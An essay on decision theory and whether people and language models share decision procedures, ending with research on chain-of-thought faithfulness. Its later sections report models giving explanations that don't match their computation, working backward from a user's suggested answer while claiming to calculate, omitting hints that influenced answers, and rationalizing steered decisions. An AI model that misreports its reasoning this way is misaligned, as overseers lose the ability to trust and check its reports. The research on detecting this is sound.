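Schwarz rewrites the story. A gene causes cancer and separately causes a desire to smoke so strong that people with the gene would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone else has at most a mild wish to smoke. You don't have the gene, but you don't know that, and you can't tell by introspection how strong your desire is. Everyone with the gene smokes, so if you refrain, you can be confident that you are healthy. EDT therefore tells you to refrain, although refraining does you no good. Schwarz isn't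 completely sure that the story is coherent, since you have to weigh your options without knowing how much you want them.

*Smoking Lesion Steelman* makes a similar repair. It calls the original problem ill-posed and replaces the smokers with agents who can't read their own source code and don't know their own utility function, which measures how much they value each outcome. By contrast, an artificial agent that could read its utility function would learn nothing new about its goals from its own act.

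Ahmed suggests that someone who is deciding to smoke becomes confident that she will, and so learns about her desire before she acts. Schwarz replies that if she is certain she will smoke, she has already made up her mind, and EDT can no longer assign a value to refraining. If she is only fairly confident, smoking would still be further bad news.

Huttegger treats deliberation as a loop. An agent in Newcomb's problem begins unsure what she will do. Her current probability of taking only the opaque box is evidence about what it contains, so she updates her beliefs about its contents. This changes how good each option looks and therefore how likely she is to choose it, and the process repeats. Huttegger shows that for some plausible versions of this process, EDT and CDT end up agreeing. They can still disagree when the agent expects not to be fully effective, or when the predictor knows more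 about how she decides than she does. The second exception could easily cover people, who are often poor judges of how they reach decisions.

So the medical stories are weak evidence against EDT. Even Schwarz, a critic of EDT, says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Ahmed and Huw Price have convincingly argued that such cases would have to be highly unusual. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that the tickle defence gives a version of EDT that recommends smoking, though they think EDT has the same underlying weakness in other problems where the defence doesn't help.

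### Job interviews and poker faces

If the tickle defence works against the lesion, it also threatens many supposed everyday examples of Newcomb's problem. Soares has argued that such problems are everywhere because we constantly leak information about how we make decisions. For instance, untrustworthiness shows in a person's face, and a job candidate who will be bold in an interview walks in with a confident manner that the interviewer likes.

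These cases look like ordinary causation when spelled out. Seriously considering a betrayal may cause the guilty expression. Once I have considered it and my face has shown it, deciding to behave well won't undo the expression. Similarly, a candidate who resolves beforehand to be bold becomes more confident as a result, and a causal reasoner can approve of that. But a candidate who was shy on the way in can't retroactively improve the first impression by acting boldly at the end.

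Soares answers that the bold candidate still has to do something during the interview that causal reasoning wouldn't recommend. A defender of CDT can reply that someone who has truly committed themselves no longer has the timid option, so CDT has no choice left to get wrong. I think this reply is right when people see the interview coming and can bind themselves, but less convincing when they can't do either. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize this because they think relying on precommitments is burdensome and clumsy, and that a good decision theory should let an agent act as she would have committed herself to act. Their argument requires the other person's reaction to depend on how her reasoning will come out. If it depends only on what her face revealed earlier, the case has the same structure as the smoking lesion.

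### A culture that shaped both players

The example of the generous and ungenerous towns has the same structure as the smoking lesion, with the town as the common cause. In the money game, suppose a shared culture replaces the town. The players are equally likely to share a culture in which each pays 90% of the time or one in which each pays 10% of the time. The match rate is again 82%, and c is 0.64 until I learn which culture it is, when c drops to 0.

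I can also learn which culture it is by watching others play. If I see someone else from the same culture pay, I think it 90% likely that the culture is generous before I make my own choice, and c drops to 0.39. This is still above the threshold of 1/3, so paying is worth 17 cents more than refusing. If I see a second person pay, I could learn little more about the culture from my own choice. Then c drops to 0.08, and paying leaves me 76 cents worse off on average. An evidential reasoner in this example should stop paying once they are more than about 92% sure which of the two cultures it is.

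The tickle defence can also make c 0 without any strangers. Suppose culture acts through a generous impulse, which 90% of people feel in one culture and 10% in the other, and that people normally follow it. If I notice the impulse in myself, I should expect the other player to pay with probability 0.82. But if I then calculate what to do, and my calculation has no connection with the culture, my decision gives me no further evidence about the other player. I can expect $2.46 if I refuse and $1.46 if I pay. If I don't feel the impulse, I can expect to gain 54 cents if I refuse and lose 46 cents if I pay. In both cases c is 0, even though I never find out which culture I am in.

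Suppose the players are a person and a language model, and the shared culture is the human writing that influenced them both. If the person knew nothing else about human beings, their own payment could be strong evidence about the model's.

No actual player knows so little. Anyone old enough to play has watched far more than two people decide whether to be generous, and has read about many more, so their own choice adds only one case to the many they already know. They don't know how training on human writing produced the model's behaviour, or how a company's later training changed it, and their own choice is no evidence about either.

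A common culture might leave a larger c in one case, when the players consider an unfamiliar argument such as "we think alike, so I should pay". People have plenty of experience of ordinary generosity, but little of how others respond to an argument like this. If the same writing made both players more or less receptive to it, my finding it convincing could be new evidence about the model. A metatickle wouldn't remove that evidence until I had finished thinking. But the link would still run through the shared writing, so a functional reasoner would want a further reason to think that we were computing the same thing.

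### The predictor that checks passports

The common causes so far, such as a lesion or a culture, have no minds. MacAskill's predictor, which bases its predictions only on whether you are Scottish or English, relies on such a cause.

Suppose there are equally many Scots and English, that 80% of Scots take one box, and that 80% of the English take both. A predictor that fills the box only for Scots is right 80% of the time. A second predictor simulates each person and is also right 80% of the time, whatever their nationality and whichever choice they make. The average winnings are as follows.

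| | Passport predictor, one box | Passport predictor, both boxes | Simulating predictor, one box | Simulating predictor, both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $800,000 | $201,000 | $800,000 | $201,000 |
| Scots | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $800,000 | $201,000 |
| English | $0 | $1,000 | $800,000 | $201,000 |

The predictors are indistinguishable in the top row. But people know their own nationality, and Scots who take both boxes do better against the passport predictor than Scots who take one. Nationality works as a tickle here, so EDT agrees with CDT and FDT that a Scot should take both. EDT disagrees with the other two only for someone who doesn't know where they are from. For this person, taking one box is good news about their passport, so EDT recommends it, but FDT still recommends taking both.

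MacAskill thinks that this undermines FDT. Most ways of predicting people don't involve running their algorithm, so FDT would recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, yet the intuition in favour of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. I doubt that last claim. If a Scot knows that the box is full for every Scot, it is hard to see why they should give up the extra $1,000.

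A predictor that relies on my past choices is harder to classify. If I know my record, EDT treats it like a passport and recommends taking both boxes, although the record still depends on the decision function that produced it. So evidential and functional reasoners classify this predictor differently.

### Is there a line at all?

MacAskill argues that no sharp line separates a statistical regularity from a prediction. Suppose a lesion-like process makes people take only one box and also physically causes money to be in that box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose an agent observes the process, sees that it will make someone take only one box, and puts the money in by hand. This is a prediction, so FDT presumably recommends taking only one box. MacAskill questions why the agent's involvement should change the recommendation.

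An agent who looks only at the process just passes information along, like someone who checks passports, and a functional reasoner can take both boxes in each case. *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) makes the related argument that when genes influence a choice, the proper comparison is with a predictor who makes her predictions come true by interfering with the choice. Such a predictor doesn't have to know anything about how people reason.

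MacAskill's other series, which turns a simple process into a full predictor by tiny steps, is more troublesome for FDT. At some step, it has to switch from recommending both boxes to recommending one.

A sudden switch in advice isn't absurd in itself. Suppose a predictor simulates me perfectly with probability w and otherwise checks my passport. I know I am English, so the box is empty unless the predictor simulates me and finds that I take one box. Taking one box is worth w × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000. As w rises smoothly, the advice switches from two boxes to one when w passes one in a thousand, much as a shopper changes brands when one price rises slightly above another.

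This works because w measures how much the prediction depends on me. MacAskill's series has no such number. The passport checker could also ask about my home town, then my reading habits, then my views on decision theory, and finally for a minute-by-minute record of my thoughts. At each step, an evidential reasoner can ask how much evidence her choice would add to what she already knows, and the answer can change gradually. A functional reasoner has to ask how much the prediction would have changed if her function had given another answer. FDT has no way to measure this for the middle steps, so the series exposes a gap in the theory, even though the two ends are clear enough.

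A language model that predicts what a person will do could be almost anywhere in this series. It might rely on dialect and subject matter, much as the predictor relied on a passport, or it might work through the considerations the person would weigh. A high match rate is compatible with both. To tell them apart, one could give people who share all such traits different reasons to pay or refuse, and see whether the model's predictions change when their choices do. Even this would not show whether the model had learned the steps of their reasoning or only which reasons usually lead to which choices.

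## A record of human answers and a model that extends it

It is possible, at least in principle, to match a person's every answer without reasoning at all. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that does this. English has a finite number of words and a typist can type only so much in an hour, so there are only finitely many hour-long typed conversations. A large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible. To make the replies convincing, they imagine a definite character, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine stores the list on tape. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. It then does the same with the longer conversation, and so on. It can keep up its side of any conversation for an hour, yet in Block's view it has "the intelligence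 of a toaster". (*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, agrees about the toaster but holds that the machine's way of talking gives it away, not its inner workings.)

Programmers call a stored record of answers a lookup table. In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of a program that needs the products of numbers up to 100. It can multiply each time, or it can look up the answer among 10,000 stored ones. A table of conversations with twenty remarks of ten words each, in a simplified English of 850 words, would need about 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

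Suppose anyway that I play the money game against such a table, and that its entry for "$1 for $3" is the answer I am about to give. Whether I should pay depends on how that answer got there, as in the case of the scribe in Paris.

If somebody filled in the table by running an exact description of my brain on every possible input, the entry came from my own decision function and would be different if that function gave a different output. A functional reasoner should therefore pay. Yudkowsky traced the table's words back to their source in the same way when writing about consciousness. He compared the table to a cellphone, which can talk about consciousness because there is a person on the other end of the line. If Block had instead filled in the answers he thought his aunt would give, the entries would depend on her only to the extent that his idea of her did.

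Suppose that a random process generated the entries and they match my answers by luck. The table would stay the same if my function gave a different answer, whereas the distant calculator would show something else if the sum were different. The entries therefore don't depend on my function, and a functional reasoner should keep the dollar. One could object that looking up an answer is also a procedure, so any table that matches me everywhere computes my decision function, wherever it came from. But then any coincidence that went on long enough would count as dependence.

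An evidential reasoner who was certain of the match would pay even the lucky table, because c would be 1. But it is hard to see how anyone could be certain. Suppose the table has matched my last 20 yes-or-no choices. A random table would do that about once in a million tries, and would still have only an even chance of matching the 21st. Anyone who can be certain of the 21st match before I choose must have some way of predicting me.

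Yudkowsky also considers someone who searches a vast bin of random tables for one that matches a particular person. The words in that table also trace back to the person, because the table was chosen to match them. Training a language model is rather like this, because it selects for a match with what people wrote and would have produced a different model if they had written something else. So a trained model's answers depend on the human answers in its training text.

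### Filling the gaps

Almost none of the conversations people have with a model appear word for word in its training text, so the model has to extend the record of human answers. It can do this in more than one way.

Suppose the record contains thousands of decisions by one woman. Each time, she could pay $1 to give a stranger some larger sum, and she paid whenever the stranger would get at least $2. She might be following a ratio rule, paying if the stranger gains at least twice what she pays, or a difference rule, paying if the stranger gains at least $1 more than she pays.

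| Cost to her | Stranger gains | Ratio rule | Difference rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1.50 | refuse | refuse |
| $1 | $2 | pay | pay |
| $1 | $3 | pay | pay |
| $10 | $15 | refuse | pay |
| $0.20 | $0.60 | pay | refuse |

The rules agree whenever the cost is $1, so no number of $1 decisions can distinguish them. If the woman follows the ratio rule and the model learns the difference rule, their answers will always match until the price changes. Decisions at other prices would rule out the difference rule, but other wrong rules would still fit. A record that lacks only ten yes-or-no situations can be completed in 1,024 ways. Which one a model ends up with depends on its design and training as well as on the record. Researchers have measured failures outside the training data in Centaur, a model trained on ten million human choices.

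In the $1-for-$3 game, both rules lead the player to pay. But besides the price, a player who takes the argument for cooperation seriously has to consider whether the other player decides as she does, and what follows if so. If she never considered this while someone was recording her choices, her record doesn't determine how the model will respond to the argument.

### What a complete record leaves open

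Even a complete record would give us only the woman's decision function, not what she wants or how she gets from her wants to her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function assigns a value to each action in each situation, and so represents the person's goals. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and so contains all the person's rationality and biases. The pair fits the person's behaviour π when p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer can't help.

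They then show that every reward function fits, given a suitable planner. The woman may be kind and good at getting what she wants, but there are stranger possibilities:

- She has no goals (R is 0 everywhere), and her planner would produce the same behaviour whatever her goals were.
- R is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for everything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
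- R is −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for everything else, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

One can also reverse both halves of the true pair. The reversed planner, −p, does with any goals what p would do with the opposite goals, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. For example, a woman who hates strangers and is hopeless at harming them behaves exactly like a woman who is kind and competent.

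Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help if, like Armstrong and Mindermann, we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. The three strange pairs take little more than a program for the behaviour itself, so they are among the simplest that fit. Reversing the true pair adds only a couple of minus signs. The true pair is probably longer than the strange ones because it has to specify every bias exactly, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and the true planner has to include the size of each effect. Their results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could always invent a language in which the true pair is a single character.

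The kind woman and the incompetent hater have the same decision function, so a functional reasoner can treat them alike in the money game. Their different goals matter once someone uses goals inferred from the record to do more than reproduce it. The same record supports both sets of goals, but an AI that competently pursued the kind woman's would help strangers, while one that competently pursued the hater's would harm them.

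People do infer one another's goals, and they often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about sensible behaviour that they didn't get from observation alone. A language model has an advantage because people often explain their motives in writing. But writing an explanation is also behaviour, and we can't learn much from it without assuming that people usually get their own motives right. A model might come to share that assumption, but it could reproduce people's choices and explanations without it.

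### Predicting a person and being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting human text is a harder task than being a human. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. The person who wrote it only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it, which is much harder. Similarly, a person asked for random words can say anything, such as "morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", but the model's task is to predict each word. The model also has to predict which mistakes people will make. And a predictor need not work like the thing it predicts, as when a person predicts how a flint will chip. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it would be surprising if models solved this task by thinking the way humans do.

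The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, which compares a language model to an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar without getting drunk herself. Repeatedly adjusting her brain to improve her predictions wouldn't make her drunk either, because if she were drunk she might confuse one drunk with another. People sometimes predict what an angry friend will do by letting themselves feel a little angry. According to the supplement, this works only because human brains share a basic structure that language models lack.

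Several readers who commented on the 2023 essay objected that it describes the training task and then draws conclusions about the trained model. One pointed out that people also have prediction tasks with no upper limit, such as predicting the signals from their own eyes, but don't have to do them perfectly to live a human life. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related objection that a brain predicts the next piece of sense data in the same sense that a language model predicts the next word, and we don't take this to settle how people think.

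If we reverse the list in the example of the primes, so that the primes come first, the model has to work out their product, as the writer did, though perhaps by other steps. Similarly, when someone gives their reasons and then reports whether they paid, a model may have to weigh the reasons much as the writer did to predict the report well. But if the text begins "I kept my dollar", the model has to predict the decision before it has seen any reasons. So the same training can push a model towards the writer's computation or away from it, depending on the order of the text.

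The pseudonymous writer janus prefers to call these models "simulators". A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay quotes janus as saying that one can give such a model a situation and have it continue step by step, in keeping with what it learned from its data. *The persona selection model* applies a similar idea to assistants, and adds that later training draws out and refines one of the model's many characters. Anthropic says that human-like behaviour appears to be the default, and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement says that we shouldn't expect human-like behaviour to appear by itself, and that companies that deliberately train for it may get only a better mask.

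Human-like behaviour can't settle whether a model shares the human decision procedure or only imitates human outputs, because a good enough actress could behave the same way. *The persona selection model* also relies on more direct evidence about how models generalize and what happens inside them.

For a functional reasoner in the money game, though, it may not matter whether the actress is drunk. In their 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that an agent facing a good enough predictor in effect has a "twin" inside the predictor's mind. If the actress works out what I would do by going through my reasons, and then does it, her choice depends on my decision function even if she thinks my reasoning is foolish. The supplement accepts that simulation is sometimes the best way to predict, and denies only that simulating something usually turns the predictor into that thing.

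This could fail in two ways. The actress might step out of character when a dollar is at stake, which would make her skill at playing me irrelevant. Or she might never go through my reasons at all. According to the supplement, good reasoning under uncertainty often keeps track of many possibilities instead of playing one out in detail. A forecaster can give accurate odds of rain without following each cloud, and a model could give accurate odds that I will pay without weighing anything I would weigh.

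### What competent behaviour requires

Some kinds of competent behaviour reveal something about what an agent has learned. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that pursue given goals in an environment where each action leads to various results with fixed probabilities. They prove that if an agent does well enough at a wide range of goals that take many steps, an observer can recover those probabilities from its choices.

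The method is to ask the agent either-or questions. Suppose a button opens a door some unknown fraction of the time. We tell the agent to choose between two levers now. If it pulls the left lever, it succeeds if the door opens at most 60 times in the next 100 presses. If it pulls the right lever, it succeeds if the door opens more than 60 times. A competent agent pulls the lever that gives it the better chance. We repeat the offer with 61, 62 and so on. If the agent switches from the right lever to the left at about 70, the door opens about 70% of the time.

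The recovered probability differs from the true probability P by at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and δ is how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. For a door that opens 70% of the time, an agent that handles 101 sub-goals and does at least 90% as well as the best possible agent gives an error of at most about 7 percentage points. Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error was low, even though their agents failed completely at some goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can observe only part of their environment.

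This result is strong evidence about what an agent knows, but much weaker evidence about how it decides. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Because their method uses only the agent's choices, an enormous lookup table that met the same standard would also contain a world model. They also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it reaches in a single step while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities, and the money game takes only one move. Even if a causal, an evidential and a functional reasoner shared an accurate model of how often people pay, they could still disagree about whether to pay.

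### Which way the dependence runs

Block contrasts his machine with a two-way radio. The person at the other end of a radio hears each question before answering it, but the machine's programmers can influence the conversation only through what they stored on the tape beforehand. A trained model is like the tape in this respect. The people who wrote its training text made their choices before training ended, and I make mine afterwards. Something I write today may help train a later model, but I am not playing against that model.

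My choice doesn't come from the model's either. I may have picked up habits from text that models wrote, but whether this model pays in this game can't affect me before I choose.

By the definitions of functional decision theory, this puts the two players in different positions. Suppose the model is a pure copyist, like the scribe. If the people it copied computed my decision function, then when I imagine that function giving a different answer, I must also imagine a different record and so a different model. The argument doesn't work in reverse. The model's rule is to repeat what is in the record, so a different output from that rule would be a copying error, which would leave the people as they were. To have a functional reason to pay, the model would have to compute, when it chooses, something that I also compute.

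My own argument has a weak point too. Other people wrote nearly all of the training text, so the model was shaped mostly by their answers, and I still need a connection between their answers and mine. If 70% of them paid and 30% refused in the same situation, they can't all have computed the same function, so at most some of them computed mine.

My choice and the model's can each be evidence about the other even when only mine influences the model's. Suppose the model learned from my own answer to this game years ago. Neither of us knows whether I paid or refused, each was equally likely, and I am sure to answer the same way again. The company later made the model more generous, so that it always pays if I paid and pays half the time if I refused. If I pay now, the model certainly pays, and if I refuse, it pays with probability 0.5. My c is therefore 0.5, and paying is worth 50 cents more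 to me than refusing. If the model pays, there is a two-thirds chance that I pay, and if it refuses, I certainly refuse. Its c is about 0.67, so paying is worth a dollar more to it than refusing. An evidential reasoner in the model's place therefore has a stronger reason to pay than one in mine, even though all the influence ran from me to the model. A functional reasoner in the model's place would have no such reason, since my answer doesn't depend on the model's copying or on what the company did to it later.

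## A language model adds two numbers

Nobody knows whether language models do most tasks in steps anything like a person's. Addition is a partial exception, because researchers have traced how several models do it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. When they gave it "36+59=", it answered 95, the same answer a schoolchild would give.

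To add 36 and 59, the schoolchild adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Claude works along several paths at once. One path adds something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. Another uses only the last digits. Claude has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, much as people memorise their addition tables. Together these results give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5, and the trace contains no carrying step.

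The researchers then asked Claude how it got the answer, and it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. They traced this conversation too and found that the same paths as before had produced the 95. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever internal adjustments improved its answers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether further training could make a model's explanations match its computations, and whether a model's access to its own workings would help it explain them better than another model could.

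### How the tracing works

Single neurons, the basic units of a model, are hard to interpret because each one typically does several unrelated jobs. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of the model, made up of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and the researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, they calculate how strongly the active features affect one another and the answer. They then discard the weak connections and group similar features by hand, which leaves a diagram of the main steps.

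The diagram describes the substitute model, so the researchers check it by changing features inside the real model. For example, Claude correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", and the diagram shows a path from Dallas through Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

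The researchers checked part of the addition method using a list of academic references. Claude was about to write the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1995 (1959 plus 36), and the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active. When they replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude wrote 1998.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successes they published capture a small fraction of what the model does. The diagrams also don't explain how the model decides which earlier words to draw on, since the method takes this as given. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model with known workings, a substitute of this type could replace a long chain of steps with several short parallel ones and still match the model's behaviour. Claude's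 method of addition consists of parallel paths, so this is a reason for some caution, although the *Polymer* experiment did change the real model's answer in the predicted way.

### Clocks and carries

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe another method in three mid-sized models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. These models represent a number a partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles, with coordinates

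cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each circle works like a clock face with T hours. On the 10-hour clock, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9. Moving the hand forward 9 hours from 6 takes it past the top to 5, the last digit of the sum. On the 100-hour clock, the same operation gives 95.

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with one number changed, then replaced its internal state for that number with a state for the original number, rebuilt from the size and the circles alone. This pushed the model back towards the original answer almost as strongly as restoring the original state did (7.21 against 8.34 on their measure). They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, but they suspect it uses the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

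Nikankin and colleagues studied the same three models in 2024 and concluded that the models use a collection of heuristics in particular neurons rather than a definite algorithm. The two accounts may describe one process at different levels of detail. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the clock could be one of several methods a model combines. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for each digit position. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that there is still no unified account.

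Models that use different steps can make different mistakes. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had the model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers at a time. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it needs to know what to carry from columns it hasn't reached. Wen and colleagues found that it tracks the carry as a continuous quantity,

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

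where r₁ is the total of the next column to the right, r₂ the total of the one after that, and so on. In 6288 + 1048, the hundreds column has Φ = 12/10 + 16/100 = 1.36, which rounds down to a carry of 1. Their theory is that the model's estimate of Φ is slightly noisy. The noise does little harm at 1.36, but if the true value is 0.99 and the estimate drifts above 1, the digit comes out one too high. The observed errors did cluster near these thresholds. A child who carries from right to left has no reason to slip more often at 0.99 than at 0.5.

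### Does the dilemma have a correct answer?

A model and a child are still like the two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, even though they add by different methods, because both answers depend on the sum. This is true even of the part Claude has memorised. Claude learned that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5 from text in which people had mostly added correctly, so if the sum were different, it would have memorised a different digit. Errors weaken the dependence a little, since a noisy estimate of Φ in Qwen3-4B has nothing to do with a child forgetting to carry.

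The child and the model agree because there is a correct answer. Teachers mark 94 as wrong, and training makes a model less likely to write it. Hofstadter's argument for superrationality assumes that a one-shot dilemma also has a correct answer, which all perfectly rational players will find. If so, a person could cooperate with a model that reasoned well, even if it thought nothing like a human and had never been trained to imitate people.

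But 36 + 59 is 95 whether or not anyone else is adding. In the money game, whether I should pay depends on how the other player decides, except according to causal decision theory. According to superrationality, paying is correct because we will all reach the same answer, and we will all reach the same answer because there is a correct one. But players who were all convinced by the dominance argument would also reach the same answer, and they would refuse to pay. Hofstadter would say that ending up with less money proves they made a mistake. A causal decision theorist would reply that they made no mistake, because none of them could have made the others pay. Nobody can settle this disagreement by checking the players' working, as they could with a sum.

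Some parts of the problem have correct answers. If two players accept EDT and put c at 0.5, they should both conclude that paying is better, however they work it out. But arithmetic doesn't establish that they should accept EDT.

Imitation training doesn't teach models which choice is correct in the Prisoner's Dilemma. People who write about sums mostly agree, but those who write about the dilemma defend both choices, so a model that predicts their writing well has to be able to continue either argument. Finished assistants also differ widely in how often they cooperate, which suggests that they haven't all found the same correct answer.

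A model's steps matter much more when there is no correct answer apart from what the human procedure produces. If two methods of addition disagree, at least one contains an error, and correcting it brings them closer together, but two ways of deciding about the dollar may disagree without either containing an error. A model that learned to make human-like choices through different steps could therefore diverge from people in any situation its training didn't cover.

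An evidential reasoner doesn't need to be certain that there is a correct answer. As with the partner who might be flipping a coin, the reasoner needs only a probability above 1/3 that one exists and that both players will find it. This assumes that the two choices are otherwise independent and that my choice gives me no evidence about which case I'm in. This reasoning helps only a player who hasn't yet decided what the correct answer is, since someone already sure that it is "refuse" will refuse.

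### Reasoning written in advance

Claude explained its sum after answering, so the explanation can't have helped to produce the answer. Many current models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. If Claude had first written that 6 and 9 make 15 and then carried the 1, it might really have followed the schoolbook method, line by line. It would still have added 6 and 9 in its own way, but it and the child would have followed the same written steps.

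The same could be true of a decision. Suppose a model writes "the other player reasons as I do, so we will probably choose alike" and then pays because of that sentence, as a person might. This is a shared step only if the text influences the choice and includes whatever determined it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires both of a "faithful" explanation, meaning a correct causal account of how the model reached its output.

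Lindsey and colleagues traced one case in which Claude's written reasoning was accurate and another in which it wasn't. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, it computed the square root of 64, as it wrote. In the other case, they asked for five times the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't work out without a tool, and told it that the user had got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 as if it had calculated it, but it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5.

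*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), from Anthropic, contains the best-known test for this sort of omission. The researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours option A. If the model's answer changes to match the hint, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint's influence. It did so 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeats the test on 12 models with 498 questions and reports rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These results depend somewhat on how the text is classified, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

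Models' final answers also omit things that appear in their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning referred to the hint but the answer shown to the user didn't. In another 11.8%, neither referred to it.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thinks these hints are too easy to be a fair test, because a model can use them without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* reports an experiment with maths problems that the models had failed on ten out of ten attempts. The researchers supplied clues to the answers, some of which took work to decipher. One required the model to count the characters in a Latin phrase and add 4,002. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing, METR found only three in which a model plausibly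 hid both the clue and the working. But the researchers had to use an unusual prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, which they acknowledge could have made the models mention the clues more often.

### Do the written steps do any work?

One can also test whether the text matters by changing it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that the small model Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly, changed one step of its written reasoning (a 2 might become a 7), deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. They did this 21,238 times.

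| | Ignored the change | Noticed and corrected it | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The split between the first two columns depends heavily on the instructions given to the model that classifies the results, but the last column doesn't. Jia and Mu conclude that the text constrains the answer more on harder tasks. I would be careful about the converse, because a person who finds a wrong number in their notes may silently correct it, which doesn't show that the notes were useless.

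Other experiments suggest that difficulty matters. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained small programs called probes to read a model's eventual answer from its internal state as it wrote. On questions mostly requiring recall, the probes could often do this almost from the start, while the model was still writing as if undecided. On graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged gradually as the model wrote. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they finish writing, and that later steps don't change its probability. But in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models could give the right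 answer after their first step in fewer than 5% of the cases they eventually got right.

Written reasoning can also control a decision without improving it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) tests models that choose how to move based on what they see. Corrupting one strong model's written reasoning cut its score from 72.14% to 11.84%, and reversing only the direction words cut it to 16.8%. Yet this model did better when it wrote no reasoning.

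The experiment closest to the money game involves a simple choice between acting and not acting. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave models requests along with software tools that might or might not be suitable. Before a model had written a word, a probe could predict whether it would use a tool, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then pushed the model's internal state towards the opposite choice. When the model reasoned in writing, stronger pushes reversed between 11% and 79% of its decisions, while pushes in an unrelated direction reversed none.

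The model often rationalized the reversal in its written reasoning. For example, one request was to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without the push, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but after the push it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

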